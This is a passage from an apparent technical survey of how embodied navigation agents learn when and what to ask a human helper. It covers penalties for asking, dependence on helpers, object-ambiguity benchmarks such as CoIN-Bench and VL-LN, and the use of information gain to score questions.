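| 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 0.88 | Asks at all six |
| 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.40 | Asks at the hard junction |
| 0.40 | 0.49 | 0.42 | −1.40 | Never asks |

The best policy is to ask everywhere when the penalty for asking, c, is below 0.037, to ask once when c is between 0.037 and 0.33, and never to ask when c is above 0.33. The designer presumably wants the agent to ask once, and a wide range of penalties produces that behaviour here.

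That range exists only because one junction is much harder than the others and the agent can tell which one it is. If all six were equally hard, or looked the same to the agent, the best policy would switch from always asking to never asking at a single value of c. A penalty for asking can therefore reduce how often an agent asks, but the agent will ask selectively only if its input distinguishes hard places from easy ones.

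The agent learns when to ask by trying actions and becoming more likely to repeat those that led to a higher return. It doesn't calculate whether asking is worthwhile. Chi and colleagues' agent, which learned when to ask, asked less as the penalty for asking rose.

### Dependence on the helper

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Good Time to Ask*, barely penalized questions. Their agent searched simulated kitchens for objects such as an apple or a bowl. It earned 10 points for finding the object and lost 0.01 for every step. A question counted as one step, so c was 0.001 in the units above.

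The agent could ask only whether the target was in view. If it was, the helper marked the target's pixels in the camera image. In familiar kitchens, the agent asked at 35% of its steps and succeeded in 70.9% of episodes. An agent trained without a helper succeeded in 35.2%.

Zhang and colleagues then took the helper away, and the success rate fell to 4.8%, much lower than that of an agent that had never had help. The agent had probably learned to wait for the marked pixels rather than to recognise an apple.

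To address this, they made the helper available in only some training episodes and gave the agent an input indicating whether the helper was there. The table shows success rates for familiar object types.

| Helper available in training | Familiar kitchens, no helper | Familiar kitchens, helper | New kitchens, no helper | New kitchens, helper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 35.2% | – | 18.6% | – |
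| 25% of episodes | 40.6% | 51.6% | 23.1% | 35.7% |
| 75% of episodes | 33.9% | 72.1% | 18.1% | 50.1% |
| Always | 4.8% | 70.9% | 1.3% | 71.4% |

In familiar kitchens, an agent trained with a helper that is absent a quarter of the time works about as well alone as one trained without help, and it does no worse with help than an agent that always had a helper in training. In new kitchens, however, its success rate with a helper is 21 percentage points lower than that of the agent that always had one.

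The better agent for a new kitchen therefore depends on how often someone will be around to answer. By these figures, the agent that always had help has the higher average success rate if a helper is available in more than about 44% of episodes. But it is almost useless without one, and most people would probably prefer a robot that still works when they are out.

The small penalty for asking also led to many unnecessary questions. Zhang and colleagues estimated how much the agent should already know about the object's location from everything it had seen. In familiar kitchens, the agent that always had a helper asked 58% of its questions when it should have almost known the location. The figure was 75% for the agent with a helper in three quarters of its episodes and 86% for the one with a helper in a quarter. These figures are probably too high, because the estimate assumes a perfect memory,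 which the agents didn't have.

### Adding an ask policy to a finished navigator

Singh and colleagues added help-seeking to an existing object-search navigator without retraining it. They trained a separate small network, the ask policy, to decide at each step whether the navigator or an expert should act. The network takes the navigator's internal memory of the episode as input. In training, the expert was a program that had access to the shortest path. As in Igbinedion and Karaman's later system, the expert takes over the controls instead of answering questions.

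The navigator trained on 75% of the available homes, and the ask policy trained on the other 25%. The ask policy therefore learned from a navigator that had not memorised the homes it was in, which avoids the problem that made the VNLA agent ask too rarely.

The agent lost 10 points for a failed episode, 1 point for the first request, and 0.01 for each step the expert took. Singh and colleagues reason that once a person has stopped to help, giving two directions is hardly more trouble than giving one. The expert took 17 steps per episode on average, a penalty of 1 + 17 × 0.01 = 1.17 points. That much help is worthwhile if it raises the chance of success by at least 12 percentage points. After the first request, more help adds little to the penalty, so this reward favours one long hand-over rather than many short ones.

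Some users mind interruptions more than others, so the team trained a single policy that users can adjust. In each training episode, they drew a failure penalty between 1 and 30 and gave it to the ask policy as an input, which lets users choose their own value when using the robot. With a penalty of 30, the same 17 steps of help are worthwhile even for a gain of just four points. With a penalty of 1, asking lowers the reward more than failing does, so the agent does best by never asking.

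The navigator alone succeeded in 52% of episodes in new homes. It succeeded in 86% when the expert took about 12% of the steps, and in more than 92% when the expert took 17%. An agent that asked at random needed the expert for 41% of its steps to pass 90%. When the expert could take only 20 steps per episode, the ask policy succeeded in 70% of episodes and Chi and colleagues' margin rule in 61%. The simpler rules had a small advantage because their navigator had trained on all the homes.

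Chi and colleagues had found little difference between a margin threshold and a learned trigger when the helper was reliable. One likely reason for the different result is the task. An agent following a described route tends to become unsure at a particular junction. In a search, an agent may be confident at every step yet spend 100 steps looking in the wrong rooms. The margin reflects only the current step, but the navigator's memory can also reflect how long the search has lasted.

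When the navigator is weak, the ask policy gives most of the steps to the expert. With a navigator that moved at random, the expert took 99% of the steps. In a harder task, where the agent had to put a room back in order, success rose from 7% to 90% with the expert taking 39% of the steps. The expert alone would have succeeded 93% of the time, so most of the improvement probably came from its help.

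Freezing the navigator also prevents it from learning from the help it receives. Singh and colleagues warn that it may repeatedly ask for help from the same position, which would annoy a user. HANNA's teacher guards against this by never marking a second request at the same position.

### Habits learned from one helper

A trigger trained with one helper may fail with another. The best evidence comes from Singh and colleagues, who replaced the expert program with 11 people in 131 episodes. The agent's success rate was 81.6% with help from people, 87.7% with help from the program, and 55.7% without help.

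In many of the failures, the person ended the episode when the object was in sight but more than a metre away, which didn't count as a success. The expert used in training was a program that, unlike these people, knew exactly where to stop, so training gave the ask policy no incentive to leave that decision to the navigator.

The policy coped surprisingly well with an unreliable helper. When the team replaced 40% of the expert's actions with random ones, success was still 80.2%. With 80% random actions, success fell to 61.8%, slightly better than with no help, and the expert's share of the steps rose from 11% to 20%. A random step is often easy to undo in a search, and the expert's next correct action takes the new position into account.

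A wrong answer does more damage when the agent has to interpret it. Zhang and colleagues trained their agent on perfectly marked pixels, then tested it with distorted marks. Its success rate in familiar kitchens fell from 70.9% to 58.8%. Training should include several helpers, some of which make mistakes, because success with one perfect helper is weak evidence of how the agent will do with a family of four.

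### Learning what to ask for

The agents described so far can make only one kind of request. *A Framework for Learning to Request Rich and Contextually Useful Information from Humans* (2022), by Khanh Nguyen, Yonatan Bisk and Hal Daumé, lets the agent choose what kind of information to request. According to Singh and colleagues, the agent learns a separate policy for requesting different kinds of information about its situation, its goal or a sub-goal, such as the objects in view or the type of room.

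This choice matters because agents need different information at different times. A lost agent needs to know where it is, while one already in the right room needs to know what the object looks like. Singh and colleagues object that a person may find it hard to give information in these forms. Few people would answer a robot with a list of detected objects. The objection is probably weaker now that a language model can turn an ordinary sentence into such a list.

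Whether asking helps can depend on what the answer contains. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the marked pixels with a yes or no, success in familiar kitchens was 32.8%, slightly below the 35.2% achieved without a helper. When the helper answered with a sentence giving the object's colour, rough distance and position in the image, success was 74.3%. Sentences also did better than marked pixels for new objects in new kitchens, with 42.6% success compared with 26.3%.

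*ELBA* uses a fixed threshold to decide when to ask but learns which question to choose. Its agent does household tasks such as boiling a potato. A trained model scores each candidate question-and-answer pair by how well it matches the agent's current situation. In new rooms, the share of completed tasks rose slightly, from 4.9% to 5.7%.

The agent asked an average of 44 questions per task. A version that asked every three steps did somewhat better but asked an average of 102. In one failed episode, the agent had to put salt shakers in a cabinet and asked about the cabinet's colour before it had picked up a salt shaker. A model that scores relevance could easily rank this question highly because the cabinet was relevant to the task, but the answer wasn't useful yet. For the free-form questions, the agent's own planner also supplied the answers, so asking couldn't give the system any new facts.

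### Rewards written by a language model

In most of these experiments, asking for help was a single extra action the agent could choose. A multimodal language model also has to compose the question, which makes learning by trial and error much harder because most strings of words are useless. In *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help*, Ramrakhya, Chang and colleagues (2025) addressed this by using another language model to determine which questions to reward.

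The Ask-to-Act task is a fetching version of instance-goal navigation. The user says "Bring the cup and place it on the coffee table", but the home contains several cups and the user wants one in particular. The agent must look around, find the candidates, ask what it needs to know, and deliver the right cup. It either chooses one of 116 ready-made skills, such as going to a table or picking up an object, or writes a question. The questions must be about the object's appearance, location or size, and the simulated user answers only yes or no.

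Before training, the language model Llama 3 receives a complete description of each scene, including the target. It writes down the sub-goals of the task and every sequence of questions that would identify the object. The reward at each step is then:

r = 10 · success + 2.5 · sub-goal + useful question − 0.05 · question over budget − 0.01

The first two terms apply when the agent completes the task or a sub-goal. The rewards for useful questions add up to 1 per task, so if the task requires three questions, each useful one earns a third of a point. Suppose four cups are on a table and the user has said no to the red one. Asking about the blue cup earns a reward, but asking whether the cup is on the table doesn't, because all four are. The budget is normally the smallest number of questions that can identify the object.

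Questions are also at a disadvantage when a language model chooses the agent's actions, because they are usually longer than other actions. The model produces an action token by token, and the probability of the whole action is the product of the token probabilities. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a three-token action has a probability of 0.73 and a ten-token question has a probability of 0.35. Ramrakhya and colleagues correct for length by averaging the log-probability over the tokens.

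Researchers trained LLaVA-OneVision, a small model with half a billion parameters, and compared it with the much larger GPT-4o, which received instructions but no training for the task. They also trained the small model by imitation on about 40,000 successful examples. All the test homes were new, and the harder test requests needed more questions than any request in training.

| Agent | What it receives | Success, familiar kinds of request | Success, harder requests |
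|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, instructions only | Camera images | 25.2% | 19.8% |
| GPT-4o with worked examples | Text list of objects found so far | 61.8% | 49.2% |
| GPT-4o with worked examples | Text list of everything in the home | 96.2% | 94.7% |
| Small model, imitation | Camera images | 48.2% | 34.1% |
| Small model, rewards | Camera images | 89.8% | 65.2% |

With camera images, the small model trained on rewards beat GPT-4o by 65 points on familiar kinds of request and 45 points on harder ones. It also beat a version of GPT-4o given an accurate text list of what it had found, by 28 and 16 points. But GPT-4o succeeded almost every time when it was given a full written list of the home's contents and a few examples. It could evidently work out what to ask, and mainly struggled to find the objects and keep track of them.

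GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models are far better at this. Sheng and colleagues' navigator used questions well without a separate trigger, though its task was different and its helper more generous. The advantage of special training over a well-instructed model is probably much smaller now than the table suggests.

Asking questions accounts for about 56 percentage points of the trained agent's success rate on tasks with familiar kinds of request. When Ramrakhya and colleagues trained the same small model without the ability to ask, it succeeded in 33.7% of these tasks, less than the 37.3% expected from picking a matching object at random and delivering it with a perfect planner.

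Simpler rewards didn't work. With a reward only for completing the task, the agent never succeeded and never asked a question. It probably never completed the full sequence of searching, asking, picking up and delivering by chance, so it had no success to learn from. With rewards for sub-goals but not for useful questions, the agent learned to ask questions but not which ones to ask. It asked 3.8 times as many as necessary and succeeded in 34.9% of tasks, about the same as the agent that couldn't ask.

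The imitation-trained model again seems to have asked about as many questions as its training examples contained, even when the task required more. It asked 1.5 times the necessary number on familiar kinds of request but only 0.8 times the necessary number on harder ones. The model trained on rewards asked about 2.5 times the necessary number in both cases. Any agent that learns from recorded dialogues could copy the rate of asking in the same way, including agents trained for VL-LN, a benchmark for finding particular objects through conversation.

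That is still a lot of questions, because the penalty for asking is small. Each question over budget subtracts 0.05 points from the reward, while success adds 10, so c is only 0.005. For an object that two questions could identify, the agent would typically ask about five, and the three extra questions would subtract 0.15 points. An increase of 1.5 percentage points in the chance of success would offset that. When the team trained agents with larger budgets, allowing up to four extra questions without a penalty, both success and the number of questions went up.

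The simulated user was also unusually easy to talk to, since it always knew which object it wanted and answered yes or no correctly. A real user might answer "Is it the red cup?" with "the one I had this morning". The agent was not trained on such answers, and to use this one it would need to remember which cup the user had that morning.

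## Asking which object is meant

If someone says "find the picture" in a house with six pictures, the navigator can search every room and still be unable to determine which picture to stop at. The same kind of ambiguity arose when Ramrakhya and colleagues' agent had to fetch one particular cup. Other groups have tested their navigators on two shared benchmarks of this kind, so we can estimate how much the questions themselves help.

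### Checking each candidate against the user's answers

*Collaborative Instance Object Navigation* (Taioli, Zorzi and colleagues, 2025) introduces AIUTA, a module that decides when to ask the human for help. An existing search program, VLFM, steers the agent toward the edge of the explored area that seems most likely to lead to an object of the target category. AIUTA takes over whenever the object detector detects an object of that category.

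AIUTA uses two models. A small image-and-text model looks at the camera image, and GPT-4o works from the text. Suppose the detector has found a picture on a wall:

1. The image model describes the picture. GPT-4o reads the description and asks for missing details, such as whether the person in the picture is wearing a shirt. The image model answers, and the program adds the answers to the description.
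2. GPT-4o turns each detail into a check question, such as "Is the wall light-blue?" The image model must answer yes, no or "I don't know". The program drops details about which the image model is unsure.
3. GPT-4o compares the remaining description with everything the user has said and scores the match from 0 to 10. At 7 or above, the navigator accepts the picture and stops. Below 5, it moves on without asking. In between, it asks the user a question, adds the answer to its list of facts, and scores the picture again, for up to four rounds.

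The uncertainty in step 2 is the entropy of the three possible answers divided by its maximum, and the cut-off is 0.75. If the probabilities are 0.8 for yes, 0.15 for no and 0.05 for "I don't know", the result is 0.56 and the program keeps the detail. If they are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the result is 0.82 and the program drops the detail.

The check questions test whether the image model has misread the scene, while the question to the user resolves ambiguity about which object is meant. Separating them is sensible because the user doesn't have to answer questions that could be answered from the camera image. The user's answers also describe the target rather than the picture in front of the agent, so "it's black and white" can rule out other pictures later.

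Like the entropy triggers, this check can't catch a detail that the image model gets wrong with confidence. Taioli and colleagues tested it on 502 questions about household images, adding a point for a right answer, subtracting one for a wrong answer, and giving nothing for abstaining. Abstaining when unsure scored 21.1 out of a maximum of 100, a modest improvement over the 15.9 for always answering.

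### What AIUTA achieved

CoIN-Bench has 1,649 episodes. Each is set in a house with at least two *distractors* (other objects of the same kind as the target), and about five on average. The simulated user is an image-and-text model with a photograph of the target. The navigator has up to 500 actions to stop within 25 centimetres of a marked viewpoint.

| Navigator | What it receives | Familiar categories | Familiar categories, new names | New categories |
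|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLFM | Category | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| OVON, trained on similar tasks | Category | 8.2% | 15.9% | 2.6% |
| PSL, trained to find places from images | Full description | 8.8% | 8.9% | 4.6% |
| AIUTA | Category and the user's answers | 7.4% | 14.4% | 6.7% |

AIUTA asked an average of between 1.1 and 1.7 questions per successful episode. These averages exclude failed episodes, which were the great majority, so they don't show how often AIUTA questioned the user and still failed.

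Taioli and colleagues attribute VLFM's near-zero scores to its inability to tell one picture from another. But *Collaborative Instance Object Navigation* reports in a supplement that VLFM stopped at a distractor in only 3.4%, 0.8% and 4.6% of episodes. It rarely stopped in the right place for any object of the right kind, so choosing the wrong one can't have been its main problem. AIUTA also rejects false detections and keeps searching, which probably explains much of its improvement over VLFM.

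A test with parts of AIUTA removed also suggests that the number of questions matters less than perception. The full version succeeded in 14.5% of episodes with 1.7 questions. Without the self-checking in steps 1 and 2, it succeeded in 8.6% with 2.7 questions. Without the rule for skipping poor matches, it succeeded in 9.9% with 4.6 questions. But the percentages are consistent with a sample of 152 episodes, in which these gaps would be only seven to nine successes.

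Twenty volunteers then replaced the simulated user in 40 episodes. The navigator succeeded in 42.5% of them with either kind of user, which Taioli and colleagues take as evidence that the simulation is reliable, though 40 episodes are too few to rule out a sizeable difference. The 42.5% success rate is three to six times the scores on the full benchmark. The team had picked episodes in which the detector could find the target, so most of AIUTA's failures on the full benchmark probably had little to do with its questions.

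### Collecting the candidates first

AIUTA judges each object as soon as it finds one, so it may accept the first that roughly fits. *ProCompNav* (Kwon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) collects five candidates before asking anything, unless it runs short of time. It then looks for a detail that only some candidates have, asks the user a yes-or-no question about it, and discards the candidates that don't fit the answer. In one example, the answer to "Is there a red box nearby?" eliminated three dressers, and the answer to "Is there a TV on top?" identified the right one.

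With five equally likely candidates, the best possible series of yes-or-no questions averages 2.4 questions, since three of the candidates take two questions to identify and the other two take three. ProCompNav averaged 2.2, which is about as few as possible.

The table gives results for familiar categories in CoIN-Bench. Kwon and colleagues counted a stop within one metre as a success, so these scores aren't comparable with the ones above.

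| Method | Success rate | Questions | Length of the user's replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIUTA, rerun with the same models | 10.5% | 1.2 | 110 tokens |
| Collects candidates, asks open questions about each | 17.5% | 4.1 | 460 tokens |
| ProCompNav | 23.7% | 2.2 | 4 tokens |

Collecting candidates first added seven points, and comparing them with each other added another six.

In 436 of the 831 episodes, the target was never among the candidates, so no question about the candidates could have identified it. In the other 395, the navigator picked the right object 261 times, or 66%, compared with 20% for a random choice from five. This is good evidence that the questions identify the target. The navigator then failed to reach the target in 64 of those 261 episodes. Because the target was so often missing from the candidates, even perfect questions and perfect walking would have raised success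 only to 48%.

Wrong answers to yes-or-no questions are harmful because the navigator never reconsiders a candidate it has discarded. When Kwon and colleagues reversed 20% of the answers, success fell from 23.7% to 17.1%. When the user instead said "I don't know" 20% of the time, success fell only to 21.2%, since the navigator could ask about something else. Designers should therefore make it easy for users to say they aren't sure.

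All 20 participants in one study preferred short questions to open-ended ones. They took a median of 2.7 seconds to answer the short questions, compared with 9.3 seconds for the open-ended ones. In a second study, 14 of 20 participants preferred to get all the questions together rather than spread over the search.

The first study also gives reason to doubt that simulated users answer like real people. In the rerun of AIUTA, the simulated user wrote about 90 tokens per reply. When people answered open-ended questions in Korean, 89% of their replies had three words or fewer. A navigator that relies on a full description of a cabinet and its surroundings may get only "the brown one" from a real person.

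### Asking the way as well

The users in CoIN-Bench only describe the object. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *VL-LN Bench*, also let the navigator ask for directions. Their benchmark, VL-LN, has three types of question:

- An *attribute* question asks what the target is like ("What color is it?").
- A *route* question asks where to go. The helper describes the first four metres of the shortest path, using nearby objects as landmarks.
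- A *confirmation* question asks whether this is the right object. The helper says yes if the target is in the centre of the view and within three metres.

GPT-4o sorts the questions into these types and answers the attribute questions, while fixed rules produce the other answers. The navigator's initial instruction gives only the object's category, as in "Search for the chair".

Huang and colleagues generated 41,891 training trajectories with a program that asks questions as it explores a house. It asks an attribute question at the start and a confirmation question whenever an object of the right kind comes into view. Each time it chooses where to explore next, it has a 10% chance of being sent towards the target, and it asks a route question when it picks that direction. The timing of the route questions is therefore mostly random. A navigator that imitates these trajectories can learn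 to follow directions, but it is unlikely to learn when it needs them.

The team trained one navigator with these dialogues and another on similar trajectories without them. Over 500 test episodes, the first succeeded in 20.2% and the second in 14.2%. The first asked fewer than two questions per episode. With its questions switched off, it succeeded in 15.4%, so the answers account for about five of the six percentage points between the two navigators.

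### Why a full description isn't enough

Huang and colleagues also gave the navigators a full description that fits only one object in the house, such as a deep grey chair with a black backrest near a computer and a television. With this description, the navigator trained without dialogue succeeded in 22.4% of episodes, up from 14.2%. It still failed in more than three quarters of episodes, even with no ambiguity about which object was meant.

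With both a full description and dialogue, success reached 25.0%. The 375 failures were distributed as follows:

| What went wrong | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the right area but didn't recognise the target | 150 | 40.0% |
| Stopped at another object of the same kind | 124 | 33.1% |
| Stopped near the target but not close enough | 55 | 14.7% |
| Never reached the right area | 46 | 12.3% |

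The top two rows make up 73% of the failures, and Huang and colleagues count both as detection errors. The description fitted only one chair, so when the navigator stopped at the wrong one, it must have failed to match the words to what it saw, rather than been misled by an ambiguous description. The navigator was in the target's area at some point in 59% of the episodes, more than twice as often as it succeeded.

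The navigator without dialogue failed to reach the right area 84 times and the one with dialogue failed 46 times, so route questions seem to have helped. But many of the extra visits to the right area ended in some other failure, because the navigator still had to recognise the chair when it got there.

The clearest evidence comes from an experiment in which people took over each role in 100 of the episodes, starting from just a category.

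| Navigator | Helper | Success rate | Questions per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 93% | 2.0 |
| Person | GPT-4o and rules | 91% | 9.7 |
| Trained model | Person | 16% | 1.5 |
| Trained model | GPT-4o and rules | 17% | 1.7 |

Replacing the helper barely changed the success rate, while replacing the navigator changed it by more than 70 points. With a human helper, the trained model asked nearly as many questions as a person did, so asking too few doesn't explain its failures. Huang and colleagues argue that people asked better questions. They may be right, but people are also much better at recognising a chair from a description and remembering which rooms they have searched. Nobody tested people without a helper, which is needed to separate the effect of their questions from the effect of these other skills.

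People asked the simulated helper nearly five times as many questions as they asked another person. It could not answer some of these questions, and people also tended to ask for confirmation after they had already found the target. Tests with a simulated helper can therefore give a realistic success rate but a quite unrealistic number of questions.

A question meant to settle which object the user wants can itself apply to several objects. In one of the few failures between two people, the navigator asked, "Are the stairs in front of me?" and the helper said yes, but two staircases were in view and each person meant a different one.

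### Scoring questions without any walking

If recognition and walking cause most failures, the success rate is a poor measure of how well a navigator asks. *Benchmarking Interaction, Beyond Policy* (Zorzi, Taioli et al., 2026) therefore introduces QAsk-Nav, which scores questions separately. The model gets a description of the target and sees one picture at a time. For each picture, it can ask the user questions before deciding whether it shows the target, and a wrong decision ends the episode. Every picture before the last is a distractor, and many were made by editing a photograph, for example to change a sofa's colour or swap the painting above it.

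The table gives averages over six levels of description, from just a category to a description with colour, surroundings and a distinctive feature.

| Model | Correct decisions | Episodes with every decision correct | Questions per picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion parameters | 0.08 | 0.00 | 2.74 |
| AIUTA's question module | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.15 |
| Light-CoNav, 7 billion parameters | 0.45 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
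| Qwen3-VL, 30 billion parameters | 0.32 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.96 |

The share of episodes with every decision correct is a safer measure than the share of correct decisions. Since the target always comes last, a program that rejected every picture would get most decisions right but never complete an episode.

The weakest model asked the most questions, nearly three per picture. Gemini 3 Flash asked about one per picture and was right almost every time. Its scores were similar when people, rather than a model, answered its questions, so its success didn't depend on a simulated user.

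Given only a category, the 30-billion-parameter model nearly always acted without asking and scored 0.02. It seems to have treated "bed" as a request for any bed and accepted the first one it saw. Light-CoNav scored 0.06 with only a category. With the fullest description, the first model scored 0.54 and Light-CoNav scored 0.68. Both models therefore did worst where a question would have helped most. They apparently check whether the picture fits the request, but they should also check whether other objects would fit it. AIUTA did far better than both with only a category, scoring 0.42, but it scored just 0.20 with the fullest description.

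Zorzi and colleagues built Light-CoNav by fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on examples that label each picture as the target, not the target, or uncertain, with a question for each uncertain one. In navigation, it takes about 2.5 seconds per interaction, compared with 186 seconds for AIUTA.

The improvement mostly disappeared when the navigator had to move. On CoIN-Bench's episodes, with new descriptions, Light-CoNav succeeded 12.2%, 14.2% and 9.6% of the time in the three category groups, compared with 10.5%, 14.9% and 7.8% for AIUTA. Both used VLFM to search, so neither could find a target that VLFM missed.

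The same experiment also tests how much ambiguity matters. AIUTA originally scored 7.4%, 14.4% and 6.7% in runs where it started with only a category. In the new runs, it started with a detailed, mostly accurate description, and a better model simulated the user. Together these changes raised its success rate by at most three percentage points.

Zorzi and colleagues didn't test Gemini 3 Flash in navigation because they consider it too large for a robot. That reason is no longer very convincing, since the navigators tested by Zhou and colleagues and by Sheng and colleagues run on large commercial models. It would be useful to test how much Gemini 3 Flash's skill at asking questions could improve a search program as weak as VLFM, though ProCompNav's failures suggest the improvement would be small.

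### Keeping the answers on a map

A good answer also stops being useful if the navigator forgets it. If the helper says "turn right at the brown table", the navigator has to retain that advice through several rooms and dozens of images. *SAIN* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) stores each type of answer in a form that the navigator can use for the rest of the episode, and it needs no training for the task.

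The system adds the user's answers about the target's appearance to a list of facts and compares every new candidate with that list. It labels each candidate on the map as rejected, pending or confirmed. The navigator approaches a pending candidate for a closer look and may then ask the user to confirm it. The user's answer changes the label, so the navigator doesn't return to an object the user has already ruled out.

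To use a route answer, the system first lists possible paths on its map and has a language model choose the one that best fits the words. It then draws a corridor around that path. When deciding where to explore, it multiplies the score of each unexplored edge by

1 + 3 · exp(−d² / 2σ²)

where d is the distance from the corridor and σ sets its width. An edge in the middle of the corridor gets four times its normal score, and one far away keeps its normal score. Suppose the left-hand hallway looks more promising, with a score of 0.5, but the helper's directions lead to the right-hand one, which scores 0.2. The corridor raises the right-hand hallway to 0.8, so the navigator goes right. A weaker bonus continues in the same direction beyond the end of the path and fades as new directions arrive.

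On VL-LN, the system succeeded in 25.4% of episodes, compared with 20.2% for Huang and colleagues' trained navigator, but it asked 4.6 questions to the other's 1.8. Cao, Liu and colleagues also limited the questions by type:

| Questions allowed | Success rate | Questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.6% | 0 |
| One attribute | 20.6% | 1.0 |
| One attribute, three confirmation | 17.4% | 1.8 |
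| One attribute, one route, one confirmation | 22.0% | 2.1 |
| One attribute, three route | 22.6% | 2.7 |
| One attribute, unlimited route and confirmation | 25.4% | 4.6 |

The first question, about what the target looks like, produced nine of the 14 points gained. It also cut the average episode from 468 steps to 248, because the answer gave the navigator a description to compare the candidates with.

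Adding only confirmation questions lowered success by three points. Cao, Liu and colleagues say that confirmation is useful only after the search has turned up plausible candidates, but that would explain why success didn't improve, not why it fell. The drop may be due to the helper's rule, which is to say yes if the target is in view and within three metres, even if the navigator is asking about another chair next to it. The navigator then marks the wrong chair as confirmed and stops there. Failures in which the navigator stopped away from the target rose from 198 to 225, which fits this explanation, although the loss of 16 successes could be partly due to chance.

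The strongest evidence for storing answers comes from a version that asked for directions but had no corridor bonus. It asked 4.8 questions per episode and succeeded in 19.0% of episodes, slightly less than the version that asked only one attribute question.

### How much of the success comes from asking

The earlier calculation for two mugs extends to any number of objects, and it explains why the same question helps some navigators much more than others. Suppose k objects fit the request equally well, and r is the chance that the navigator finds, recognises and reaches an object once it knows which one to look for. Asking raises its chance of success from r/k to r, so the question is worth

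r − r/k = r · (1 − 1/k)

With six pictures, the question is worth 0.17 to a navigator with r = 0.2 and 0.75 to one with r = 0.9. A user who would accept a penalty of 0.2 per question should want only the second navigator to ask. Better perception therefore makes questions more valuable, at least when the request is ambiguous.

*GG-Nav* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) shows that perception can still improve considerably. In 68% of 373 failures by an existing navigator on VL-LN, the target had appeared in the navigator's camera images. Like many navigators built on large models, it passed only a few of its images to the model. In 41% of the failures, the target had appeared briefly in images that the model never received.

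The paper's own navigator runs on a model with only four billion parameters. It examines every image recorded since its last decision, draws a box around each object of the right kind, and numbers the object, trying to keep the same number for the rest of the search. This lets it ask about a chair it just passed and can no longer see.

| Version | Success rate on VL-LN | Questions per episode |
|---|---|---|
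| Sees selected images only | 20.8% | 2.4 |
| Sees every recent image | 36.8% | 2.8 |
| Also marks and numbers the objects | 42.0% | 3.0 |

Seeing the extra images raised success by 16 points, while the number of questions rose by only 0.35. No change to the questions has had as large an effect on this benchmark. AIUTA, which Zhu and colleagues also ran on VL-LN, asked 5.4 questions per episode and succeeded in 4.0% of episodes.

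GG-Nav succeeded in 30.0%, 31.9% and 19.6% of episodes in the three groups of CoIN-Bench, the best results in Zhu and colleagues' comparison. MTU3D, a navigator that never asks questions, reached 27.8%, 26.5% and 8.7%. In the first group, choosing at random among the target and its distractors would be right about 18% of the time, so MTU3D did better than guessing. Perhaps the targets were easier to find than the distractors, or MTU3D had more information about the target than its category. Either way, asking may have contributed little to GG-Nav's score on familiar categories. Zhu and colleagues didn't run GG-Nav with its questions switched off, which would have shown how much asking helped.

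GG-Nav's questions are also very simple. The program that generated its training data asks whenever a new candidate appears, and 84% of its questions are yes-or-no questions about a single object. If a navigator meets six chairs in random order and asks "is it this one?" about each, it needs 3.5 questions on average to find the right one. ProCompNav's questions about distinguishing details need fewer answers, but they depend on the navigator describing every candidate correctly. Asking about each chair in turn avoids that risk, though the user has to look at a picture every time. The two kinds of question take different amounts of effort to answer, which *Ask When It Pays* accounts for by giving each of four question types its own penalty.

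## Measuring whether a question was worth its cost

A high success rate doesn't show that a navigator asked well, because when questions carry no penalty, the safest policy is to ask as many as possible. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues give the standard argument. If a question changes only what the agent knows, the agent can still do whatever it would have done without the answer, and it will change its plan only if another looks better. An ideal agent therefore does at least as well on average if it asks.

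Asking for help can make navigators perform worse, as it did for DialNav's in new houses when the helper mistook their position. But with a well-informed helper, a navigator can succeed even if many of its questions are of little use. Zhang and colleagues' agent, which searched simulated kitchens for objects, succeeded in 71% of episodes in new kitchens while asking questions at 42% of its steps. They estimated that 94% of those questions barely reduced the agent's uncertainty about where the object was.

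QAsk-Nav scores the questions without having the agent navigate, so it doesn't measure how much they would help during navigation. Other researchers measure how much information an answer gives the navigator, subtract a penalty for each question, or limit the number of questions and measure how success changes.

### Information in bits

*Expected information gain* is the average drop in entropy that an answer produces:

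EIG(q) = H(before) − average of H(after) over the possible answers

Suppose a laptop is equally likely to be in any of four rooms, two upstairs and two downstairs. The entropy of its location is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If the navigator asks "Is it upstairs?", either answer leaves two equally likely rooms, so the entropy falls to 1 bit. The navigator therefore gains 2 − 1 = 1 bit of information from the question.

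Asking "Is it in the kitchen?" gives the agent less information, because a yes-or-no question is most informative when both answers are equally likely. A yes, which happens one time in four, leaves no uncertainty. Otherwise, three rooms remain, with 1.58 bits of uncertainty. On average, the question reduces uncertainty from 2 bits to 1.19, a gain of 0.81 bits.

All this assumes that the helper is right. Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, worked out what happens when the helper makes mistakes, using a version of the board game Battleship. One player hunts for hidden ships and can either fire at a square or put a yes-or-no question to a partner who sees the whole board. If the partner gives the wrong answer with probability ε, the gain is

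EIG = H₂(ε + (1 − 2ε)p) − H₂(ε)

Here p is the chance that the true answer is yes, and H₂ is the entropy of a two-way split. The human partners answered 92.5% of questions correctly. At that rate, the agent gains 1 − 0.38 = 0.62 bits by asking "Is it upstairs?", so the 7.5% error rate removes more than a third of the information.

Information gain can also be used to identify questions that are useless no matter how the helper answers. In the same game, 18.5% of the questions from the language model Llama-4-Scout and 14.6% of those from GPT-4o had zero information gain.

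Information gain, counted in bits, doesn't measure progress towards the goal. "Is it upstairs?" and "Is it on the left side of the house?" might each gain 1 bit, but the first could save the robot a flight of stairs and the second only a few steps across a landing. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested a version of their program that valued questions by information gain instead of expected reward. On ambiguous factual questions, this version was almost as accurate as the original, but it and a simple entropy threshold asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

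Grand and colleagues use both quantities. Their program picks the question with the highest information gain, then asks it only if the answer should raise the next shot's chance of hitting a ship enough to justify the delay. This compromise seems sensible for navigation too, because information gain is fairly easy to estimate for a list of candidate questions, and the decision to ask still depends on how much the answer should improve the chance of success.

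### Four kinds of question, four prices

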